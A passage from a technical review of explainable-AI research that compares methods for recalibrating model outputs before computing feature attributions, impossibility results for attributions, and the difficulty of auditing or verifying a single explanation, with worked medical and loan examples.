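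A likely reason is that an overconfident network's probabilities barely change when evidence is removed from the input. With two classes, if the raw score for one class drops from 6 points above the other to 4, its probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. At a temperature of 2, it falls from 0.95 to 0.88. Meaningful Perturbation weighs this fall against the size of the region removed, so the temperature affects which region it selects. Scafarto and colleagues had not tuned the method's settings, and they suggest calibrating when tuning is not feasible. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the scale of the outputs rather than their accuracy.

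They did not try LIME or SHAP, and they left out three other methods because calibration had made little difference to them in early tests. They also acknowledge that the deletion test cannot determine whether an explanation is valid. The test's use of perturbed images is another problem, because temperature scaling on ordinary images can worsen calibration on perturbed ones, as Decker and colleagues later found for the vision transformer.

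### Explanations with intervals

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, assume that the explanation of a poorly calibrated model is of questionable value for decisions, because such a model does not reflect reality. Their method uses Venn-Abers calibration, which produces two probabilities for each new patient:

1. Add the patient to the calibration data with the label "healthy", fit an isotonic regression, and read off the patient's probability, p₀.
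2. Do the same with the label "ill" to get p₁.
3. Combine the two into a single estimate, p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, for example, p is 0.64.

To explain the prediction, the method changes one feature at a time to other values found in the data and recalculates p for each altered record. The feature's weight is p minus the average of these new estimates. Subtracting the averages of the new p₀ and p₁ values from p instead gives an interval for the weight. In one example, a patient's estimated probability of diabetes was about 0.6. Her glucose level had a weight of +0.11, and her age and number of pregnancies each had a weight of about −0.07. The interval for blood pressure included zero, so the data did not show whether it mattered.

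There is no guaranteed probability that these intervals contain the patient's own chance of illness. Suppose the calibration data consist of the 200 patients from the two clinics, all with a score of 0.7, and 140 of them are ill. For a new patient with the same score, p₀ is 140/201 = 0.697 and p₁ is 141/201 = 0.701. The interval is very narrow, but it contains neither clinic's rate of illness (0.9 and 0.5). A second problem is that the method fits the calibrator only to ordinary records but also applies it to altered ones. Changing a single feature to a realistic value reduces this problem but does not remove it.

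Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets. Repeated runs with the same model and data gave practically identical weights, because the method involves almost no randomness. When they drew new training and calibration data 30 times, the weight of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.012 for one type of model and 0.015 for another. These variances correspond to standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.12, about the size of the glucose weight in the example. The models' own probabilities varied by a similar amount. Neither test shows whether the weights are correct.

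*Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) later extended the method to several classes, and *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* extended it to numerical outcomes. The documentation of the calibrated-explanations software describes a version that calibrates separately within categories that may involve bias. Separate calibration significantly increased the uncertainty, as one would expect with fewer cases in each category.

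A faster version, *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024), already calibrates on perturbed data. It alters one feature throughout the calibration data, fits a calibrator to the result, and repeats this for every feature. Explaining a prediction then takes 0.002 seconds on average instead of 0.22. However, the method applies all of these calibrators to the score for the patient's original record. As the published algorithm is written, two patients with the same score therefore receive the same weights, even if their records differ in every feature.

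### One temperature for each level of perturbation

Decker and colleagues instead keep the usual explanation methods and recalibrate the outputs that go into them. Their procedure, ReCalX, has four steps:

1. Divide the possible perturbations into ten levels by the share of features replaced, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each level, take 200 labelled validation cases and make 10 perturbed copies of each, replacing randomly chosen features.
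3. Fit one temperature to the 2,000 copies at each level by minimising cross-entropy.
4. When explaining a prediction, divide the model's raw scores for each perturbed input by the temperature for its level. Then calculate the attributions as usual.

A few hundred validation cases give most of the improvement, and using more than ten levels adds little. The extra computation typically takes milliseconds per explanation.

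We can apply ReCalX to the earlier example of a patient with a positive blood test and a positive scan, assuming unlimited validation data. There are three levels, because the software can replace neither result, one or both.

| Features kept | Model's output | After ReCalX | Frequency of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Only the blood test | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Only the scan | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
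| Both | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When both results are replaced, the best temperature is extremely high, which moves the output to 0.5. When only one is replaced, it is about 1.39. The Shapley value for the blood test rises from +0.1 to +0.29, and the value for the scan rises from −0.1 to +0.11. These are close to the +0.3 and +0.1 that fully calibrated outputs give.

The correction works so well here partly because half of the patients are ill. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot move a probability from above 0.5 to below it. If only 30% of patients were ill, ReCalX could lower the predicted probability for the record with both results replaced only to 0.5, leaving a calibration error of 0.08.

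In the experiments, ReCalX lowered the maximum calibration error on every model and dataset. One of the largest reductions was for ResNet50, from 0.4177 to 0.0128. The maximum fell by at least 80% for all the image models, whether the inputs were perturbed with zeros or blurring. On tabular data, it fell by between 58% and 92% for seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For the eighth, the ResNet on the Credit data, it fell only from 0.0830 to 0.0773, although the average error fell by half. That model may have favoured one class at some level of perturbation, which a single temperature cannot correct. The standard network on the Pol data also still had a maximum error of 0.168, down from 0.674.

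### Tests of the explanations

A lower calibration error does not by itself show that the explanations are better. Decker and colleagues therefore used remove-and-retrain tests, proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 cases, averaged them to rank the features, removed the highest-ranked features from the data and retrained the model. If the ranking is good, the retrained model should do much worse.

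On the Electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by an average of 33% over three training runs when the ranking came from ReCalX, and by 24% when it came from the original outputs. On the four tabular datasets in the main results, removing features by the ReCalX ranking led to a larger loss wherever the two rankings differed, for both types of network. Results on six more datasets and with rankings based on LIME also favoured ReCalX.

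The retraining results are the strongest evidence for ReCalX, because the retrained models never receive perturbed inputs. However, they concern rankings for a whole population, not the explanation of one prediction. They also measure how much a new model's performance depends on a feature, which may differ from how much the original model used it. If a record contains the same blood test twice, removing one copy doesn't reduce a retrained model's performance, even if the original model relied entirely on that copy.

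Another experiment measured how much explanations changed after tiny changes to 200 ImageNet photographs. For DenseNet121 with zeros as replacements, ReCalX reduced the average sensitivity of Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, from 1.465 to 1.125. With blurring, it fell only from 1.500 to 1.425. Average sensitivity also fell for LIME and occlusion, and for the other three image models. Lower sensitivity is useful if the instability came from erratic outputs on perturbed images. But more stable explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, since a method that gave every photograph the same attributions would be perfectly stable.

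The shorter paper by Decker and colleagues compared Shapley values with human judgement in two tests, each using 200 images. The first measured the rank correlation between the attributions and the parts of an image that people considered important. The second measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside a box drawn around the labelled object.

| Model | Correlation with human attention, before and after | Share inside the box, before and after |
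|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.164, 0.240 | 0.3619, 0.3816 |
| ViT | 0.126, 0.172 | 0.3345, 0.3485 |
| SigLIP | 0.196, 0.221 | 0.4548, 0.4788 |

LIME's explanations also improved, but by less. These results fit the theory, since better-calibrated outputs should give more weight to features that are informative about the correct label, and an object is usually more informative than the background.

Neither test shows whether an explanation is faithful, that is, whether it describes what the model used. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water and scores badly on both tests, while a program that found the main object without running the network would score well. Decker and colleagues call the two measures "proxies" for whether explanations highlight informative features, and they use retraining and sensitivity instead in their longer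 paper.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should describe. Some think it should be true to the model and show how the model behaves, including its errors on strange inputs. Others think it should be true to the data and show how the features relate to real outcomes.

In an example from *RelShap* (2026), a model decides on loans using the applicant's age and "life stage", a category that depends entirely on age. The researchers added a term to the model that has an effect only when the two disagree, for instance when a 35-year-old has the life stage "older". No real applicant has such a record, so the term never affects a real decision. But Kernel SHAP fills in life stage without regard to age, and 31.8% of the feature combinations it tested were impossible in this way. Kernel SHAP gave life stage more importance as the extra term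 got larger.

An engineer looking for hidden behaviour would want to know about that term, but it is irrelevant to why a particular applicant was refused a loan. RelShap avoids impossible records, while ReCalX still uses them and changes only how confident the model's outputs are.

Someone who wants explanations to be true to the model can object that ReCalX explains a corrected model instead of the one in use, and so hides outputs such as the 0.9 the model gives for a record with both test results replaced. Löfström and colleagues would answer that a decision-maker has little use for an explanation of probabilities that do not match reality.

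Decker and colleagues share part of the concern. They accept that arbitrary changes to the outputs could distort the behaviour that an explanation is meant to describe. They therefore allow only corrections T that preserve the information about the outcome for every subset S of features kept:

I(T(f_S(X), S), Y) = I(f_S(X), Y).

Temperature scaling meets this condition because it is reversible. Anyone who knows the temperature can calculate the original probabilities from the corrected ones. It also doesn't change which class the model predicts.

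However, recalibration can change the probability being explained. ReCalX also applies a temperature to the complete record, which belongs to the lowest level of perturbation. If that temperature is 1.5, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the Shapley values add up to the difference between 0.81 and the corrected output with every feature replaced. A doctor who sees a prediction of 0.9 would then get an explanation of 0.81, unless the hospital also recalibrates the predictions it displays. An engineer can compute the explanation with and without recalibration, and a large difference is a reason to examine the model's behaviour on perturbed inputs.

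### Correcting towards the model's own decisions

MCal, a method that Sridhar and colleagues published in March 2026, also corrects the outputs on perturbed inputs, but aims for the model's original decisions instead of the true labels. If z is the list of raw scores for a perturbed input, MCal replaces it with

Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each class. It chooses both so that the corrected output predicts the class that the model chose for the unaltered input. As in ReCalX, the analyst can fit a separate correction for each share of features replaced, which worked better than a single correction for all of them.

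Unlike a temperature, the constants in b can correct a general tendency to answer "healthy" whenever parts of a scan are black. Every local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one, so standard methods find the best values for the fitting data. But with 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, so the correction may work only on the cases used to fit it. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler W when there are many classes.

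Suppose a classifier answers "tumour" for every scan from one machine, although only half of those patients have a tumour. For a perturbed scan that still shows which machine produced it, the target probability of "tumour" is near 100% under MCal and 50% under ReCalX. An explanation based on MCal therefore shows which features determine the model's decision, while one based on ReCalX shows how the model's outputs relate to illness. In this respect, MCal is truer to the model, even though it changes the model's outputs more freely.

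On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations did better with MCal on a sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-ranked features and checks whether the model stays as confident in its original prediction. MCal trains the corrected model to repeat that prediction on perturbed scans, so part of the improvement could occur without any change in the feature ranking. A remove-and-retrain test would be more informative.

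### What one temperature can get wrong

ReCalX preserves the information in each subset's output, but an attribution compares outputs for different subsets. If the temperatures for two perturbation levels differ, the comparison can change, and the change is not always an improvement.

Suppose that half of all patients have a positive blood test and, independently, half have a positive scan. The chance of illness is 70% if both are positive, 90% if only the scan is positive, 30% if only the blood test is positive and 10% if neither is. The model gives these chances for complete records. When the software keeps only the scan, the model correctly gives 80% for a positive result and 20% for a negative one. When the software keeps only the blood test, the model also gives 80% and 20%, although half of the patients with either result are ill.

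Both perturbations replace half of the features, so ReCalX fits one temperature to both. Of all the perturbed records with an output of 0.8, 65% belong to patients who are ill. The fitted temperature of 2.24 turns 0.8 into 0.65 and reduces the measured calibration error at this level from 0.06 to zero.

For a patient with two positive results, occlusion then gives these attributions:

| Feature | Original outputs | After ReCalX | Each subset calibrated separately |
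|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Scan | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The scan's attribution has improved. The blood test's attribution was correct before, because a positive blood test lowers the chance of illness for patients with a positive scan, but now it has the wrong sign. The mean squared error over the two features has fallen by half, so ReCalX can improve explanations on average while making a particular attribution worse.

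Dividing the perturbations into more levels would not help, because both subsets replace the same share of features. Fitting a separate temperature for each subset would solve the problem here, but it is practical only for small tables.

Even then, the analyst would fit each temperature to a group of patients, so a good fit could not guarantee that any one patient's explanation is right. In the earlier swab example, if all the outputs are calibrated, the best temperature is 1, and ReCalX leaves the misleading attribution of 0.25 unchanged at both clinics.

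## Can the explanation of one prediction be checked on its own?

We can check an explanation against the model it explains or against real outcomes. For the patient with a positive blood test and a positive scan, the Shapley values of +0.1 and −0.1 came from four runs of the model, and anyone who can run the model can repeat them and confirm the values exactly. But we would need outcomes to confirm that 0.7 is the right chance of illness when only the scan is kept. That altered record contains an averaged test result, so it belongs to no real patient and has no outcome of its own.

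### Borrowed labels

Analysts give each altered copy of a record the original's label, which is enough to measure calibration in a group. But altering a record many times does not produce more outcomes. When Decker and colleagues recalibrate a model on 10 altered copies of each of 200 cases, the 2,000 copies contain only 200 independent outcomes, and a thousand altered copies of one patient's record would contain only one.

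Labels from other sources measure different things. A doctor could give an opinion on a half-blackened scan, but this would show what a doctor can see in the visible half. Patients who never had the blood test do have outcomes, but doctors may have skipped the test because these patients seemed healthy.

### Running the model again

Comparing an explanation with the model is much easier, and it works for explanations in words as well as numbers. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a language model turns the output of tools such as SHAP into a written explanation. The paper's method splits a draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and running the explained model again. In the main experiment, the explained models play a survival game called Crafter. If a claim in the draft is that the player made a stone pickaxe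 to get iron, the system can remove the iron from the scene. If the player makes the pickaxe anyway, the claim is wrong, and the system deletes or rewrites it. When a test is inconclusive, the system leaves the claim out or qualifies it.

To score an explanation, another language model derived five predictions from it about what the player would do in edited scenes, and Kim and colleagues ran the player to see which came true. On average, 46% of the predictions came true, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 18% when the system only reread its draft critically. These scores are suited to comparing methods, but they do not measure the share of true statements in an explanation, because each explanation leads to different tests. On three familiar tabular tasks, the new method was only competitive with older ones. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model can often guess a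 classifier's answer in such tasks from general knowledge alone.

### What an attribution says about nearby inputs

An attribution can be computed correctly and still mislead someone who uses it to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data. The second is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

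Suppose a model predicts illness from blood pressure alone. It gives a patient with a pressure of 150 a probability of 0.6, and its average prediction over the baseline is 0.5. Completeness then requires the attribution to be +0.1, the difference between the two. But between pressures of 140 and 160, the prediction might rise from 0.55 to 0.65 or fall from 0.65 to 0.55. The attribution is +0.1 in both cases, provided the predictions outside this range keep the average at 0.5. The patient therefore can't infer from the attribution whether lowering her blood pressure slightly would lower the prediction.

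The general theorem concerns any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the rule's chance of reporting "falling" when the prediction falls, and specificity is its chance of not reporting it when the prediction rises, each for the least favourable model. For every such rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

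which a coin toss also achieves. The proof assumes that the feature is continuous, that the baseline includes some cases outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions do reveal how the prediction changes.

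A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over simple models. One family they considered includes f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

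They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

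The correct answers for this comparison came from direct queries. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature to 20 nearby values, ran the network on each and looked at the results. They recommend this approach in general: state the question precisely, then run the model often enough to answer it. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature varies over a range of width δ, and we know that the output never changes by more than L per unit. Any such change must then be noticeable over a stretch of about 2ε/L, so n random queries detect it with probability

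1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never give a false alarm. For a change of 0.01 over a range of 0.05 with L = 1, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. (If the change occurs only at the very edge of the range, half of the stretch lies outside it, and a chance above 90% takes 11 queries.) For ten features that vary together, the number rises to about 20,000.

The limit L is an assumption that queries alone cannot establish, because the model could behave differently between any two inputs we have tried. It serves the same purpose as the assumption that a patient's true chance of illness changes gradually with her record. We can check a claim about one particular altered input without such an assumption, by running the model once on that input.

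### When an explanation rules nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the recipient of an explanation already knows about the model. Someone who has only the prediction for one patient can list all the models of a given type that would produce it. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of these models and thereby restricts the possible predictions for some finite sample of other patients.

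SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP values depend on the average prediction and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with her record. With continuous features, other patients almost never share an exact value with her, so a deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of them and give any prediction inside it without changing her SHAP values. A tree of limited depth has too few boxes for this, so the same SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows the limit.

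Gradients are likewise uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but they become informative if the function's gradient is limited in size and cannot change too quickly. Collecting explanations for any finite number of patients does not help either. Günther and colleagues stress that these results hold even if the provider is honest and computes everything exactly. They accept that explanations can still be useful, for example to a developer looking for errors, who can benefit from a hint that is often right. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplying information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Their criterion is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, and they leave open what many explanations together might make probable.

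An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "the model predicts illness for patients over 60 with a blood pressure above 150", and it can be informative without such background knowledge. A rule with no exceptions fixes the model's answer for a whole region, but a rule that is right for only 95% of the region is again uninformative about trees of unlimited depth.

### Auditing with only the answers supplied

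A patient or loan applicant usually cannot run the model on inputs of their choice. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore considers an auditor, such as a group of customers who pool their letters from a bank. The auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each, but cannot choose new inputs.

They treat an explanation for an input x as a region Rₓ around x and a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to match the model f in that region. For the anchor above, the region contains all patients over 60 with a blood pressure above 150, and gₓ always predicts "ill". Gradient explanations and LIME roughly fit this form, with a linear classifier in a small ball around x. SHAP does not, because it specifies neither a region nor a classifier.

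The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the explanation is wrong about the model:

L(x) = P(gₓ(X′) ≠ f(X′) | X′ ∈ Rₓ).

The explanation loss is the share of all cases whose local loss is at least some threshold γ:

L_γ = P(L(X) ≥ γ).

If γ = 0.1 and L_γ = 0.2, a fifth of all patients received an explanation that is wrong for at least a tenth of its region. Neither formula uses real outcomes, so a model could be wrong about every patient and still have an explanation loss of zero.

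The difficulty of the audit depends on the locality λ, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, for every auditing method and every population without repeated inputs (more precisely, at every point at least one feature value has probability zero), there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat the method. With the constants from their proof, it gives an inaccurate estimate of the explanation loss at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

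1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε)).

Here ε is the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/48, γ below 1/3, and λ below the square of the second tolerance.

Suppose a record has 30 independent features, and each explanation covers half of the population on every feature. The region then contains 1/2³⁰ of the population, or about one person in a billion. With both tolerances at 0.01, 78,000 cases are too few for an audit, and with 40 features, even 46 million are too few. The numbers needed are probably much higher. With 30 features, the chance that a sample of 78,000 includes another patient in a given region is below one in ten thousand. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditing method needs about 10¹⁵ cases for 30 features and γ = 0.1, before constant and logarithmic factors. The number needed grows roughly as 1/λ in both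 bounds.

Regions often have to be this small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any linear explanation in a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. For d = 10, that limit is one case in 19,683.

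*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) studies how to estimate averages over a neighbourhood of each point. Its results also apply to audits of anchors, and they support the conclusion that very small regions require very large samples.

### The resemblance to calibration, and its limits

In a simplified version of the proof, suppose that every region contains at most one sampled patient, and that the explanations are wrong about the model's answer for 20% of these patients. In one possible case, each explanation is wrong for 20% of its region. In another, one explanation in five is wrong throughout its region and the rest are entirely correct. With γ = 0.3, the explanation loss is 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but the auditor's data look the same. A second sampled patient in each region would help the auditor tell the cases apart, because both patients would contradict the explanation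 in 4% of the regions in the first case and in 20% in the second. The actual proof uses a more complicated pair of possibilities, which the auditor cannot tell apart until some region contains on the order of 1/ε sampled patients.

Zhao and colleagues' proof about calibration also compares two populations that look the same because each patient has only one outcome. No sample is large enough to tell them apart, because a single input in the theorem has probability zero. But an explanation's region has positive probability, so the audit succeeds once enough cases fall into it.

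The auditor's problem also differs in that it comes from restricted access. An auditor who is allowed to run the model can pick one explanation, feed the model 738 realistic records from its region and estimate the local loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The auditor still needs a way to produce realistic records, which may be hard in a region that contains no known patients. No level of access would provide 738 outcomes for one patient. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call for auditors to have greater access to the model. They add that passing their audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an accurate local description can still mislead in other ways.

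### Proving that the explanation was computed as promised

A single customer cannot assemble thousands of explanations, and a bank may refuse to reveal its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution for LIME. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights without learning anything else about them. The bank and the customer each supply a random number used to choose the altered inputs, so the bank cannot try many sets and keep the most flattering one. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

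This rules out the possibility that the bank uses one model for decisions and another for explanations. It does not show that LIME's linear formula describes the model well, or that the model's probabilities match how often borrowers default.

Conversely, checking a model's predictions does not check its explanations. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compares a reliable model with a compromised one that had the same coverage, accuracy and calibration at certification. The two differed on a separate test of their explanations, and in their accuracy in later use. That test sets statistical limits on how faithful and stable explanations are under given operating conditions, so it again describes many explanations together, not a single one.

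### Uncertainty for one explanation

Instead of declaring an explanation right or wrong, software can attach an interval to each attribution. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, do this for decision trees, which sort training cases into groups called leaves and predict the frequency of the outcome in each. They imagine adding a few cases with unknown outcomes to the leaves. If n of the N cases in a leaf are positive and m unknown cases join them, the leaf's probability can lie anywhere between

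n / (N + m) and (n + m) / (N + m).

For a leaf with 20 positive cases out of 50 and two added cases, the probability can range from 0.385 to 0.423. Shapley values are weighted sums of the leaf probabilities, so it is easy to calculate how far each attribution could move. The user chooses only the total number of added cases, and the method finds the placement that moves the attribution furthest.

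In a diabetes example with two added cases, one patient's low glucose level contributed 0.137 (interval 0.133 to 0.141) to the prediction that she was healthy, and her body mass index contributed 0.130 (interval 0.122 to 0.135). The intervals overlap, so the method does not certify which feature matters more, but both clearly contributed more than her age. For another patient, glucose contributed far more than any other feature. Zhu and colleagues note that overlapping intervals do not prove that the order could change, because the two extremes may require different leaf probabilities. A stricter test would calculate an interval for the difference between the two attributions.

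These intervals measure sensitivity to a few extra cases and have no stated probability of containing a true value. In the leaf with 20 positive cases out of 50, the observed frequency of 0.4 has an ordinary standard error of 0.07, which is several times the distance from 0.4 to either end of the interval. The method also ignores possible changes to the tree's structure from new training data.

Statistical guarantees for explanations mostly concern averages. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), existing confidence intervals apply to a feature's importance across a population or to other global summaries of attributions. A conformal method from 2023 gives intervals for the Shapley values of single features, but *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) points out that its guarantee holds on average over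 inputs. That paper adapts the intervals to each input, for the contributions of whole data sources such as images or text. Like other conformal methods, however, it cannot guarantee coverage for a single input without further assumptions.

More data also narrows an interval without making the group it describes more uniform. If a tree does not use the clinic as a feature, a leaf could contain 500 patients from clinic A and 500 from clinic B, with an overall illness rate of 70%. Two added cases would give an interval only 0.002 wide, even though the illness rate is 90% at one clinic and 50% at the other.
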